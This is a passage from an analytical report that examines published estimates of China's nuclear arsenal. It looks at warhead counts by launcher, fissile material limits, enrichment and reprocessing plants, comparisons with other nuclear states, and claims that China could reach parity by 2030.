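| H-6N bomber | 20 | 1 each | 20 |
| Warheads for incoming systems | – | | 19 |
| **Total** | **867** | | **620** |

In short, 100 + 409 + 72 + 20 + 19 = 620.

The largest entry is the 150 warheads for the new silos. The FAS team thinks China has made about half of the warheads it will eventually assign to them. Half of 320 is 160, which is probably why the article's text gives "up to 160" silo warheads while the table has 150. Both numbers are higher than the "more than 100" missiles the Pentagon thinks are in the silos, so the estimate may include warheads for missiles that are not yet loaded.

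The team assumes that every DF-5B and DF-41 carries its maximum load. These 40 missiles account for 144 warheads, nearly a quarter of the total. The team acknowledges that some DF-41s may carry only one warhead, since a lighter load gives a missile more range.

The 19 warheads for incoming systems are probably not an actual count. According to a note to the table, China has made, or is making, "dozens" of such warheads, and adding 19 to 601 gives a round 620.

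### Changing the assumptions

The next table keeps the count at 867 launchers and changes one assumption at a time. The results are calculated from those assumptions and are not estimates of what China has.

| Assumption | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|
| As published | – | 620 |
| No warheads for the new silos | −150 | 470 |
| One warhead for each of the 320 silos | +170 | 790 |
| Three warheads on each of the 150 silo missiles | +300 | 920 |
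| Three warheads on a missile in every silo | +810 | 1,430 |
| Nuclear warheads for all 300 DF-26 launchers | +200 | 820 |
| One warhead on each DF-5B and DF-41 | −104 | 516 |

Together, the two downward changes give 366 warheads. Assuming instead that every DF-26 has a nuclear role and every silo holds three warheads gives 1,630. The total for the same launchers can therefore differ more than fourfold, and most of the difference comes from the silos.

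The lower totals seem more plausible than the higher ones. Putting three warheads on a DF-31B would probably require a smaller warhead than the one the FAS team assumes, and the extra weight would shorten the missile's range. US officials have disagreed about whether even the related DF-31A can carry more than one. It also seems unlikely that every DF-26 has a nuclear role, for the same reasons that led the team to assume only a third do. Empty silos would fit both the lack of visible loading and China's habit of storing warheads away from its missiles, though any warheads China has made and stored would still count toward the stockpile.

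The higher totals are more useful as a guide to what China could deploy later without digging more silos. One warhead in every desert silo would bring the total to 790, still 210 short of the 1,000 the Pentagon forecasts for 2030. (If the 19 warheads for incoming systems are meant for these same silos, the total would be 771.) China also plans to have 48 silos for its DF-5 missiles, 25 more than the table counts, and these could hold another 25 to 125 warheads. Even with those, China would have to put several warheads on some of the silo missiles or add weapons elsewhere, such as on DF-26s and submarines, to reach 1,000.

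### Why three matching figures are not three measurements

The FAS estimate also depends on the Pentagon's because of the silo warheads, which Kristensen and colleagues need to reach a total above 600. They estimate warheads from launchers for most of the arsenal, but for the silos they appear to start from the Pentagon's total and work out where the warheads not yet accounted for could be. This method will produce a total close to the Pentagon's even if the Pentagon is wrong.

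The team takes some other inputs from the US government too. The count of 300 DF-26 launchers comes from the Pentagon, and the team notes that it may include launchers for bases that China hasn't finished. The figure of five warheads for the DF-5B also comes from Pentagon reports, and a US admiral was the first to say that the JL-3 had replaced an older missile on China's submarines. Using these statements is reasonable because American intelligence agencies can see things that commercial satellites can't, but any error in them would carry over into the FAS estimate.

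SIPRI's figure adds no evidence, because its tables summarise the Notebook's findings, as Kristensen and Korda explain in a footnote. That leaves at most two bodies of evidence: whatever secret information the Pentagon used to reach its "low 600s", and the launchers that FAS can see, which would account for roughly 460 or 470 warheads excluding the new silos. The two are compatible if China has made warheads for the silos, but the visible launchers do not confirm that it has. The Pentagon doesn't publish its method, so it may also have counted silos and assumed warheads for them, in which case its estimate and FAS's would share their weakest assumption.

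FAS's count for 2019 was well above the Pentagon's, and FAS still publishes its doubts about the Pentagon's current number, so it is not simply copying the official figure. The earlier disagreement makes the team more credible, but their current agreement with the Pentagon still doesn't count as a second measurement.

### The estimate that halved in 2006

Published estimates of China's arsenal have been badly wrong before. In the early 2000s most gave about 400 warheads, according to Arms Control Wonk's *How Many Chinese Nuclear Weapons Redux 3* (2005), and the Nautilus Institute's *China’s Nuclear Forces* put the number at "less than 400". In 2006 the Federation of American Scientists revised the figure down to some 200 warheads, announcing that the stockpile appeared to be "only half as big as previously thought".

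Two years earlier, in April 2004, when China was more forthcoming than it is now, its foreign ministry stated that it had the smallest arsenal of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Britain was then thought to have about 200 warheads, so the statement implied that China had fewer. Arms Control Wonk treated the statement as credible in January 2005, when most published estimates were still twice as high.

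Later that year, *Chinese Nuclear Forces and U.S. Nuclear War Planning* (Kristensen, Norris and McKinzie, 2006) set out the lower estimate in detail. Its total of roughly 200 included about 100 warheads for ballistic missiles and 40 bombs for aircraft. The study criticised US government assessments as inaccurate, inconsistent and inclined towards the worst case. But the Federation of American Scientists' *New Report*, which announced the study, acknowledged that the estimate "largely builds on" those assessments, because China had published almost nothing.

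Outsiders now have much better evidence about launchers than in 2006. They are less likely to make as large an error as before by counting missile bases that don't exist, but they could make one by counting warheads for silos that have none.

### How a number grows as people repeat it

Arms Control Wonk (2009) documented an older example of the circular citation that Kristensen and colleagues warn about. An essay by Yang contained estimates of China's bomb material and warheads that Arms Control Wonk considered worthless. Richard Fisher cited the essay twice in work for the Heritage Foundation, and two researchers used its figures in a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses. The Center for Defense and International Security Studies used it to argue that an estimate of 400 warheads was too low. A reader who saw Yang's numbers in all three places could easily have mistaken them for independent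 findings.

The Pentagon had written that China had "likely" loaded more than 100 silos, and Kristensen and Korda credited that assessment to the Pentagon in their chapter of the SIPRI yearbook. The yearbook's June 2026 press release, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, dropped the attribution and the "likely", and said that China "had loaded hundreds of missiles" into the silo fields. Yeni Şafak's *Asian nuclear powers expand arsenals as China adds warheads* (2026) repeated the "hundreds" the same day. It also reported that China had added 20 warheads in 2025, although the 20 is only the difference between two rounded estimates, 600 and 620.

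## Counting plutonium and uranium

Every nuclear warhead needs fissile material: plutonium, highly enriched uranium (HEU) or, in most modern designs, both. China's supply of these materials therefore limits how many warheads it can have. Making either material requires large industrial plants. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a state has to produce it in a reactor and then separate it chemically from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent of the isotope uranium-235, and an enrichment plant has to raise that share to about 90 percent for weapons. If each warhead needs both materials, the one that runs out first determines the maximum number of warheads.

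### How outsiders estimate past production

China has not said how much plutonium or uranium it made for weapons, so researchers estimate the amounts from the history of its plants. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation (2026), a Japanese research foundation, used Chinese government documents and satellite images to trace each stage of warhead production. Its study group calculated from American operating records that older graphite reactors make about 0.8 grams of plutonium a day per megawatt of heat. Multiplying that yield by a reactor's power and the number of days it ran gives its output. For example, a hypothetical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat for 300 days a year would make about 120 kg of plutonium a year.

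Researchers then add up each year's plutonium production and subtract what China used in nuclear tests. They estimate HEU in a similar way, using the capacity of the enrichment plants instead of reactor power, and also subtract what went into research reactor fuel.

Small errors in the dates matter, because running the hypothetical reactor for five more years would add 600 kg of plutonium. Hui Zhang, a Chinese nuclear physicist at Harvard who has done much of the recent work on this subject, writes in *China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion* (2026) that China ended production for weapons in 1987. Kristensen and colleagues report that plutonium production stopped in the mid-1980s, while the Pentagon says only that China has not made large quantities since the early 1990s.

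That equals the whole margin of error in the standard estimate, which comes from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts. The panel estimates that China has 2.9 ± 0.6 tonnes of plutonium and 14 ± 3 tonnes of HEU for weapons, as listed in the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) profile *Nuclear Disarmament China*. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks*, from June 2026, rounds the plutonium to about 3 tonnes. SIPRI prints the panel's estimates in its yearbook, and both the FAS team and Zhang start from the same two numbers, so many citations trace back to one estimate, as they do for the warhead count.

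The true uncertainty may be larger than the margins suggest. In 2011 the panel estimated the plutonium stock at about 1.8 tonnes, well below the bottom of today's range. The estimate has since grown by 60 percent, even though the stock itself can't have grown if China stopped making plutonium for weapons decades ago.

### From tonnes to warheads

Estimating how many warheads China could make from its stocks requires knowing how much material each warhead uses, which China also keeps secret. Kristensen (2011), in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, calculated that 3,000 hydrogen bombs would need 9 to 12 tonnes of plutonium and 45 to 75 tonnes of HEU, or 3 to 4 kg of plutonium and 15 to 25 kg of HEU each. Dividing the panel's stocks by those amounts gives the following limits on the number of warheads.

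| Stock and amount per warhead | Limit from plutonium | Limit from HEU |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest stock, most per warhead | 575 | 440 |
| Central stock, most per warhead | 725 | 560 |
| Central stock, middle amount per warhead | 830 | 700 |
| Central stock, least per warhead | 970 | 930 |
| Highest stock, least per warhead | 1,170 | 1,130 |

HEU allows fewer warheads than plutonium in every row, so the ceiling is between 440 and 1,130 warheads. That range runs from below the 620 warheads China probably has to above the 1,000 the Pentagon forecasts for 2030, so the old stock could already be nearly used up or could last until the end of the decade.

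Specialists disagree within this range. Kristensen and colleagues think the old stock could support about 1,000 warheads. With the panel's central figures, each would have 2.9 kg of plutonium and 14 kg of HEU, slightly less than the smallest amounts in Kristensen's 2011 calculation. Zhang thinks there is enough HEU for only about 700 warheads and enough plutonium for about 830, which matches the middle row of the table. On his figures, 620 warheads would already contain about 12.4 of the 14 tonnes of HEU. Settling the dispute, which is over a few kilograms per warhead, would require access to Chinese warhead data.

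Even if the ceiling were known exactly, China could have fewer warheads, because a state can keep material in reserve and has little use for warheads without missiles or aircraft to carry them. Britain has about 3.2 tonnes of plutonium for weapons, according to IPFM, which is slightly more than China has, but its arsenal is much smaller. The United States has 38.4 tonnes, enough for roughly 10,000 to 13,000 warheads at 3 to 4 kg each, or about two to two and a half times its total inventory. China had about 290 warheads in 2019, less than half the number its stock would have allowed on Zhang's figures. This unused material allowed it to double its arsenal in about five years, and no one has shown that it made any more.

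Zhang argues from other countries' reserves that China will want a great deal of new material. He calculates that the other nuclear-weapon states hold enough material for 3.5 to 4.6 times their current arsenals, and that China's plutonium stood in a similar ratio to its arsenal before 2016. Keeping that ratio with 1,000 warheads would take about 80 tonnes of HEU, of which 66 would be new. The ratio seems a weak guide to what China wants, because much of the American, Russian and French surplus is left over from larger Cold War arsenals, and governments may not have chosen it as a safety margin.

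### The claim of 3,000 warheads in tunnels

Kristensen did his 2011 calculation in response to *China's Underground Great Wall*, a study by the Asia Arms Control Project at Georgetown University. The study suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear weapons, and newspapers reported that China was hiding them in secret tunnels. Nobody could inspect the tunnels, but China would have needed enough plutonium and uranium for 3,000 warheads.

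By the estimates of the time, China had 1.8 tonnes of plutonium, enough for 450 to 600 warheads, and 16 tonnes of HEU, enough for 640 to 1,060. For 3,000 warheads, it would have needed five to seven times as much plutonium and three to five times as much HEU. Warheads also use tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that decays within years, and Kristensen thought China was making only enough to maintain about 300 weapons.

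The number of launchers was wrong too. The Georgetown students and researchers had included all of China's missiles in their projection, even short-range types with conventional warheads. Kristensen estimated that China had about 240 warheads for nearly 180 missiles and aircraft. He also checked one of the tunnel sites, a valley near Kunming. The study had identified it as a base for DF-31 missiles, apparently based on a post on a Chinese military web forum. Kristensen laid a picture of a DF-31 launcher over the satellite image. The roads and tunnel entrances were too narrow for the launcher, and the site looked more like a munitions depot.

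His rebuttal of the 3,000-warhead claim has held up, even though some of its figures are now too low. The current estimate of 620 warheads is above his plutonium limit of 450 to 600 and about twice his tritium limit. The plutonium limit rose because the panel revised its estimate of the stock, and the Pentagon now says that China is expanding its capacity to make tritium. These errors don't change his conclusion, because even the highest plutonium limit in the table, from 3.5 tonnes at 3 kg per warhead, is below 1,200. The method is good at ruling out wildly high estimates but poor at choosing between, say, 600 and 900 warheads.

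Counting fissile material was also a poor guide to when China would expand its arsenal. Kristensen noted a 2009 US intelligence judgement that China probably had enough material for its immediate needs, and concluded that no vast expansion was in sight. But a country with enough material can expand without first building a reactor, which might otherwise have given outsiders their earliest warning.

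### Later high estimates

Schneider, who thinks the Pentagon's figures are too low, cites three estimates to show that China has no shortage of material. The three estimates measure different things.

James Howe estimated in 2019 that China had enough fissile material for 3,878 warheads. At 3 to 4 kg each, that would take 12 to 16 tonnes of plutonium, four to five times the panel's central figure. Howe must have assumed either far more production than the panel does or far less material per warhead. Without evidence for either assumption, his estimate has the same problem as Georgetown's.

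John Swegle and Christopher Yeaw estimated in 2021 that China had enough plutonium for 860 to 1,300 weapons. This is much closer to the panel's estimate, and most of their range overlaps with the plutonium column in the table. But they counted only plutonium, and if China's HEU would run out at 700 warheads, having enough plutonium for 1,300 doesn't let it build more. Yeaw, now a senior State Department official, said in February 2026 that China might reach parity with the United States within four or five years. By his own upper estimate, China had plutonium for only about a third as many weapons as are in the American stockpile, so it would need a lot of new plutonium to reach parity in total warheads.

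The third estimate is a forecast by Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official who runs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC), an American think tank. He concluded in 2021 that China could produce 1,270 warheads by 2030, and at least twice as many if it chose types that rely more on HEU. NPEC had asked Zhang to project what China's civilian nuclear industry could make. According to NPEC's *How Much Nuclear Weapons Material Might China Make*, China could have material for thousands of additional bombs by 2030. These figures assume China would use civilian plants to make weapons material, and they are weak evidence of how much it has now.

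Schneider is right that China could avoid an HEU shortage, but he has not shown that it has. By Zhang's figures, the old HEU would have been running low when the Pentagon reported slower warhead production. A shortage could be part of the reason for the slowdown if China had not yet begun to make more HEU, but there is no direct evidence for that either.

### Fast reactors and reprocessing plants

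China could raise the plutonium limit with two new reactors at Xiapu, on the coast of Fujian province. Both are CFR-600 fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. The first began trial operation in mid-2023 and was supplying the grid by early 2024. China hasn't announced the start of the second, but *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor* (Zhang, 2026) concludes from Chinese sources that it probably began trial operation on schedule in the autumn of 2026. Thermal images from October fit this account but can't confirm it, because both reactors discharge their cooling water at the same place.

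By some estimates, the two fast breeder reactors could yield more than 330 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for roughly 80 to 110 warheads. Kristensen and colleagues, who quote this figure, caution that other countries have had serious trouble keeping such reactors running and that some experts consider them a very inefficient way to make plutonium for weapons. China says the reactors are for civilian use only.

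There is also a legal obstacle. Zhang notes that China is not allowed to put plutonium to military use if it made it with Russian fuel and technology. Russia supplied HEU fuel for the first reactor and, according to an industry source, for the second. China could lose its fuel supplier if it broke that condition, but breaking it would not be physically difficult, and China may later switch to its own fuel. It has finished a fuel plant in Gansu province and says it has completed a production line in Baotou that could also supply the reactors. Domestic fuel alone probably would not free China from the condition, since it covers Russian technology too.

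The plutonium can't be used in weapons until a reprocessing plant separates it from the fuel. China is building three such plants at Jinta in Gansu, and the first two can each handle 200 tonnes of used fuel a year. Zhang reported in *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant* (2026) that the first has started, the second is complete, and the third is still under construction. Kobayashi also concluded in *Satellite Image Analysis* (2026) that the first plant was probably running, because steam had been rising from equipment beside it since January. An older plant at Jiuquan can process another 50 tonnes a year. How much these plants add to the weapons stock depends on which fuel China puts through them, because fuel from ordinary power reactors yields plutonium that is much less suitable for warheads.

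China used to report its civilian plutonium every year to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, but its last report covered 2016. In that report it declared 40.9 kg, according to IPFM, which would be enough for 10 to 14 warheads. The amount was small, but the lack of reports matters more now that China has a large reprocessing plant. If the reports had continued, outsiders could have compared the declared plutonium with what the plants should have produced, and a gap would have been a reason to suspect diversion. Stopping the reports is not in itself evidence of diversion, since China stopped years before the reactors and the plant began to operate.

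### The Sasakawa forecast

Based on these plants, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation study group concluded that China could have 1,000 warheads by around 2030 and about 2,000 by around 2035 if it diverts civilian plutonium to weapons. The group thinks this plutonium could supply about 100 warheads a year in the 2020s and about 200 a year from 2030, "if political risks are disregarded".

The totals follow almost directly from those rates. Adding 100 warheads a year to the 600 in 2025 gives 1,100 in 2030, and adding 200 a year after that gives 2,100 in 2035.

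The forecast for 2030 is easier to believe than the one for 2035. At 3 to 4 kg per warhead, 1,000 warheads would need 3 to 4 tonnes of plutonium, which is 0.1 to 1.1 tonnes more than the panel's central figure. Two CFR-600s could make that much in at most three or four years, if they ran well and China built up no reserve. But 200 warheads a year would need 600 to 800 kg of plutonium annually, about twice the estimated 330 kg that the two reactors could yield. China would need to build more reactors or use others it already has, such as the heavy water reactors that the group mentions.

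Kristensen and colleagues take that 330 kg estimate from Kobayashi, who was also a member of the Sasakawa group, so it is not an independent check on the study either.

The group suggests watching the next two years and argues that a continued rise in the number of warheads would strongly suggest that China has turned civilian reactors to military use. That seems too strong. The old plutonium could be enough for 800 or 900 warheads, so China could keep adding warheads through 2028 without plutonium from civilian reactors. Growth well past 1,000 warheads would be much better evidence. If an outside estimate rose only because China had loaded more silos, the increase would provide no information about plutonium.

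### New uranium from Emeishan

The Sasakawa group says the bottleneck is plutonium, while Zhang says it is highly enriched uranium (HEU). He argues that the Western debate has focused on plutonium and neglected uranium. He projects that by the end of 2026 China's commercial plants will be able to perform about 15.4 million separative work units (SWU, a measure of the effort needed to enrich uranium) a year, roughly double their capacity in 2020.

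New enrichment plants are not by themselves evidence of weapons production. Experts usually say China needs the fuel for its power stations, as NPEC's *China’s Uranium Enrichment Expansion* acknowledges in introducing Zhang's paper. China had 64 power reactors in September 2026 and was building another 38. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Expand Uranium Enrichment* (2026) reports that the United States is also expanding enrichment to fuel reactors, and that the three large plants China is now completing have implications for both power and weapons.

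Zhang's argument is that the civilian programme doesn't need this much. He adds up production, imports, exports and reactor demand from 2010 to 2025:

92.4 million SWU produced + 54 million imported − 88.8 million needed − 17 million exported ≈ 41 million left over.

He suspects one site in particular, Emeishan in Sichuan province. China has offered its other two large sites, Lanzhou and Hanzhong, for IAEA inspection, and both appear in the annual reports of its civilian nuclear regulator. Emeishan does neither. A fourth plant there was apparently complete in April 2026 and could start by the end of the year, which would bring the site to about 2.5 times its capacity before 2023, as Zhang (2026), in *Rapid expansion of China's enrichment capacity at Emeishan*, estimates from satellite images. Without Emeishan, by his calculation, China could still have fuelled its reactors through 2025 with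 32 million SWU to spare. (That figure seems to leave out exports. With them, the surplus would be about 15 million.)

Zhang calculates that if Emeishan had made only weapon-grade uranium, it could have produced about 120 tonnes by 2025, enough for some 6,000 warheads at his figure of 20 kg each. China would need only about 6 tonnes beyond its old stock for 1,000 warheads.

Zhang calls his evidence circumstantial, and part of it is weaker than he suggests. He thinks the enrichment expansion closely matches the nuclear build-up in timing. But on his figures, enrichment capacity was flat from 2019 to 2022 and jumped by nearly 40 percent in 2024. By then the Pentagon had counted more than 500 warheads, all of which China could have made from old material. The new capacity therefore fits preparations for future warheads better than it explains the existing ones. A government that expects to build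 dozens of reactors might also want a large fuel reserve, especially if it worries about imports. In its June 2026 update, IPFM named India, Pakistan and Israel, but not China, as states producing material for weapons.

Still, with a site of this size outside civilian oversight, it is hard to count on HEU to limit the build-up. In December 2026 Zhang wrote that fissile material constrains the build-up less than people often assume. That is compatible with his view that HEU would run out first, because HEU is also what China could most easily replace. Once China had replaced it, plutonium would become the limit. On Zhang's figures the old plutonium is enough for about 830 warheads, so China would need roughly 0.6 tonnes more for 1,000, unless the stock is at the top of the panel's range. The Sasakawa group can therefore reasonably call plutonium the bottleneck. China has a large plant that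 could make new HEU now, while its most promising new source of plutonium is two reactors running on Russian fuel, one of which has only just started.

### Warhead factories and the test site

China is also enlarging the factories that turn this material into warheads. Satellite images show new and improved buildings at Pingtong, where analysts believe China makes the plutonium parts of warheads, and at Zitong, where it makes and assembles other components. The Federation of American Scientists credits these findings to Renny Babiarz of the Open Nuclear Network and to researchers at VERTIC, two groups that monitor nuclear sites using public sources. The expansion suggests that China expects to keep making warheads for years. The size of the buildings isn't enough to estimate a rate, because it doesn't show how many shifts work in them or how many of the new warheads will replace old ones.

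China could also build more warheads from the same stock if a new design used less plutonium or HEU, and a lighter design would let each missile carry more of them. China stopped testing in 1996, and significantly different designs would probably need new test explosions, so a secret test would be somewhat relevant to forecasts.

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He also said China had been preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons, which is small for a nuclear explosion. China's ambassador called the accusation "completely groundless". The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which runs a worldwide network of sensors, confirmed that it detected two small seismic events near China's Lop Nur test site on 22 June 2020. It said both were far below the 500 tons at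 which its network can identify a test, and that it couldn't determine their cause with confidence. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic institute, said the data did not rule out a small natural earthquake. Kristensen and colleagues point out that the United States has published no further evidence.

The seismic record therefore neither confirms nor refutes the accusation. Images of Lop Nur show at least one new tunnel and about a dozen new buildings near the airfield, but China could use these for experiments that produce no nuclear yield. Whether the accusation is true may not matter much for the size of the arsenal. According to Zhang, the current build-up uses warhead designs that China completed before it stopped testing, so China could reach 1,000 warheads or more without another test if it had enough plutonium and uranium.

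## How China compares with the other eight nuclear states

SIPRI pointed out in June 2026 that even if China has 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as the United States or Russia has in its stockpile today. The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates from the SIPRI yearbook for all nine nuclear states in January 2026.

| State | Deployed | Stored | Stockpile | Change in stockpile since January 2025 | Total inventory |
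|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | +91 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 0 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | +20 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 | 0 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 225 | 0 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | 190 | +10 | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| Israel | – | 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | 60 | +10 | 60 |
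| **World** | **4,012** | **5,733** | **9,745** | **+131** | **12,187** |

China has about 6 percent of the world's stockpiled warheads, while Russia and the United States together have 83 percent. Between 2,100 and 2,200 deployed warheads worldwide are on high alert, meaning they are on ballistic missiles that crews could fire at short notice. Nearly all of these belong to Russia or the United States, and France and Britain have smaller numbers.

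By these estimates, the world's stockpiles grew by 131 warheads in 2025, but much of that growth may not be real. Russia accounts for 91 of them, largely because Kristensen and Korda reassessed its *non-strategic* (shorter-range) warheads. Of the other 40, they attribute 20 to China and 10 each to India and North Korea. The total inventory, which also includes retired warheads, fell by 54 because the United States and Russia are still dismantling old ones. It would have fallen further if the estimate for France had not started to include up to 80 retired warheads.

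### How certain the other figures are

Even for Russia, where the FAS team is more confident, the estimate could be off by about 200 warheads, nearly a third of China's arsenal. In March 2026 Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that Russia had about 4,600 warheads in its stockpile, while Kristensen and Korda think the number is closer to 4,400.

British and French warheads used to be among the easiest to count, but both are becoming harder to track. The British government said in 2010 that it would cut its stockpile to 180 warheads, but the number seems to have stayed at about 225. In 2021 the government raised its ceiling to 260 and stopped publishing figures. President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026 that France would add warheads and no longer disclose how many it has.

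Estimates of the smaller arsenals are even less certain. North Korea has probably assembled about 60 warheads but may have material for at least 90, so it could already have as many as Israel, which does not acknowledge having any. The estimate of 190 warheads for India includes about 26 that it might have made for additional missiles, including types not yet in service.

It is more certain that China has the third-largest arsenal than exactly how many warheads it has. Even the lowest total calculated earlier from its visible launchers, 366 warheads, is higher than the French stockpile.

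### Third, fifth or first

China ranks third by stockpile and total inventory, and first by number of ICBM launchers. It ranks fifth by deployed warheads, behind France and Britain, because it keeps nearly all of its warheads in storage.

| Measure | United States | Russia | China | US figure divided by China's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total inventory | 5,042 | 5,420 | 620 | 8.1 |
| Stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 | 6.0 |
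| Warheads for long-range weapons | 3,500 | 2,606 | 481 | 7.3 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,770 | 1,796 | 34 | 52 |
| ICBM launchers | 400 | 324 | 475 | 0.8 |

News reports often confuse stockpiles with total inventories. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) put more than 5,000 warheads in each of the US and Russian "stockpiles", but that figure is each country's total inventory. Comparing it with China's 620 makes the American lead look like eight to one instead of six to one.

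The third row counts warheads for ICBMs, long-range submarine missiles and heavy bombers, which can generally reach another continent. Russia drops below the United States in this row because about 1,800 of its warheads are non-strategic. China's 481 excludes warheads for DF-26 missiles and H-6N bombers, as well as the 19 warheads for incoming systems. France and Britain also have submarine missiles with the necessary range. India's longest-range missile, the Agni-V, flies a little over 5,000 km, just short of the usual threshold for an ICBM. North Korea has tested ICBMs, but there is no public evidence that it has a working warhead for one.

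China's lead in ICBM launchers comes entirely from its three new silo fields. Without those 320 silos, it would have 155 launchers, fewer than half as many as either Russia or the United States. If only about 100 of the silos hold missiles, the Pentagon's minimum estimate, China has about 255 loaded launchers, still fewer than either country. SIPRI thinks China could have at least as many ICBMs as either Russia or the United States by around 2030, depending on how it structures its forces.

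### Comparing the area the weapons could destroy

None of these counts takes account of yield. In the Nuclear Notebook's force table, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists most Chinese warheads at 425 kilotons. The most common American warhead, the W76-1 on submarine missiles, has a yield of 90 kilotons. The Chinese warhead releases 4.7 times as much energy, but the gap is smaller in equivalent megatons:

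- Chinese warhead: 0.425^(2/3) ≈ 0.57
- American submarine warhead: 0.09^(2/3) ≈ 0.20

One Chinese warhead of this type can therefore destroy about as much area as 2.8 of the American ones. The result below comes from the same calculation for every weapon in the two stockpiles, using yields from the Notebook for China and from Kristensen and Korda for the United States. Where a weapon has several yield settings, the calculation uses the highest.

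| Weapon | Warheads | Yield (kilotons) | Equivalent megatons |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Minuteman ICBM, W78 | 600 | 335 | 289 |
| US Minuteman ICBM, W87 | 200 | 300 | 90 |
| US Trident submarine missile, W76-1 | 1,486 | 90 | 298 |
| US Trident submarine missile, W76-2 | 25 | 8 | 1 |
| US Trident submarine missile, W88 | 384 | 455 | 227 |
| US bomber cruise missiles | 500 | 150 | 141 |
| US bombs | 505 | 50 | 69 |
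| **United States** | **3,700** | | **1,115** |
| Chinese DF-5A and DF-5C ICBMs | 11 | 4,500 | 30 |
| All other Chinese warheads | 609 | 425 | 344 |
| **China** | **620** | | **374** |

Measured in equivalent megatons, the American lead over China shrinks from six to one to about three to one, because the average Chinese warhead counts for 0.60 equivalent megatons and the average American one for 0.30. But deployed American warheads alone total about 540 equivalent megatons, more than China's entire stockpile. This estimate assumes that American submarines carry the various Trident warheads in the same proportions as the American stockpile.

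Russia's strategic warheads total about 1,000 equivalent megatons, a little under three times China's total. Its non-strategic warheads would add to this, but Kristensen and Korda give no yields for them. China's large yields also put it further ahead of the smaller nuclear states than its warhead count alone does. It has about twice as many warheads as France but could destroy more than four times the area, since the French force totals 80 to 90 equivalent megatons. Britain's totals about 50. India's totals between 10 and 22, depending on whether its warheads yield 12 kilotons, the most it has shown in a test, or 40 kilotons, which it may have reached since.

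The three-to-one figure is uncertain because it depends on outside estimates of Chinese yields. The Notebook takes 425 kilotons from recent work by Zhang. In the SIPRI yearbook, the same researchers omit the yield column from their Chinese table and say the yields are not known. Some of the inputs above are also guesses, such as 4.5 megatons for the DF-5C, which the Notebook describes only as "multi-MT", and 425 kilotons for both the bomber weapons and the 19 warheads for incoming systems.

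If the standard Chinese warhead yielded 200 kilotons, China's total would fall to about 240 equivalent megatons and the American lead would be nearly five to one. At 700 kilotons, the yield the Notebook lists for an older submarine missile, the lead would be a little over two to one. Leaving out the 150 silo warheads instead would make it almost four to one. The American total is also uncertain, because an unknown number of the bombs are an older 400-kiloton type. If all 305 B-2 bombs were that type, the lead would be 3.3 to one. So the United States probably leads by two to five times in destructive area, and only quite extreme assumptions would remove that lead.

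Equivalent megatons measure only how much ground the blasts could cover if every warhead exploded and the areas did not overlap. When a very large warhead is used on a small city, much of the area it covers is surrounding countryside. Against a hardened silo, accuracy matters more than area, and a large yield may simply compensate for poor accuracy.

### Could China reach parity by 2030 or 2031?

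In a speech in Geneva on 23 February 2026, Christopher Yeaw of the US State Department forecast that China would reach parity within four or five years. AFP's *US says China 'massively expanded' nuclear arsenal* (2026) noted that he did not say what he meant by parity. President Donald Trump had said in October 2025 that China would catch up within five years.

The claim means very different things depending on what China is supposed to match. The next table shows how many warheads China would have to add each year, starting from 620 in January 2026. The lower number is for growth over five years and the higher number is for four.

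| What China would match | Chinese warheads needed | Added per year |
|---|---|---|
| US total inventory | 5,042 | 880–1,110 |
| Russian stockpile | 4,400 | 760–950 |
| US stockpile | 3,700 | 620–770 |
| US stockpile, by destructive area | about 1,930 | 260–330 |
| US deployed warheads | 1,770 | 230–290 |
| Old treaty limit on deployed warheads | 1,550 | 190–230 |

The FAS team estimates that China added about 20 warheads in 2025. The fastest pace the Pentagon has reported is about 100 a year, and every row in the table would require nearly double that or more. At 100 a year, China would reach 1,550 warheads in 2035 and match the size of the American stockpile in about 2056.

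The last row is probably the closest to what Yeaw meant. AFP reported that, according to Washington, China was fast approaching the 1,550 deployed warheads that the New START treaty had allowed the United States and Russia. The Wire China's *Why China's Nuclear Ambitions Are Worrying the World* also raises the possibility that China is aiming for that number. But the last two rows favor the claim, because they compare all of China's warheads, most of them in storage, with only the deployed American ones. If the comparison counted only deployed warheads on both sides, China would have to go from about 34 to 1,550. To do that, it would need to make 930 more warheads and stop storing its warheads away from the missiles.

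Yeaw's own numbers don't support any of these versions. In the same speech he said China was on track to have enough fissile material for more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. A stockpile of 1,000 would be 27 percent of the American stockpile and 65 percent of the old treaty limit. "More than 1,000" could mean 1,500, but he gave no higher figure.

The Heritage Foundation's *Advantage Over Parity* had given a slower timetable in June 2024, saying the Pentagon did not expect China to reach parity for another ten years. The foundation, a conservative American think tank, was arguing that the United States may need a larger arsenal, so it had no obvious reason to understate the threat. It seems to have relied on the Pentagon's old forecast of 1,500 warheads by 2035, which is close to the treaty limit. Nothing made public since then would justify expecting parity several years sooner, and the Pentagon's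 latest report said production had slowed.

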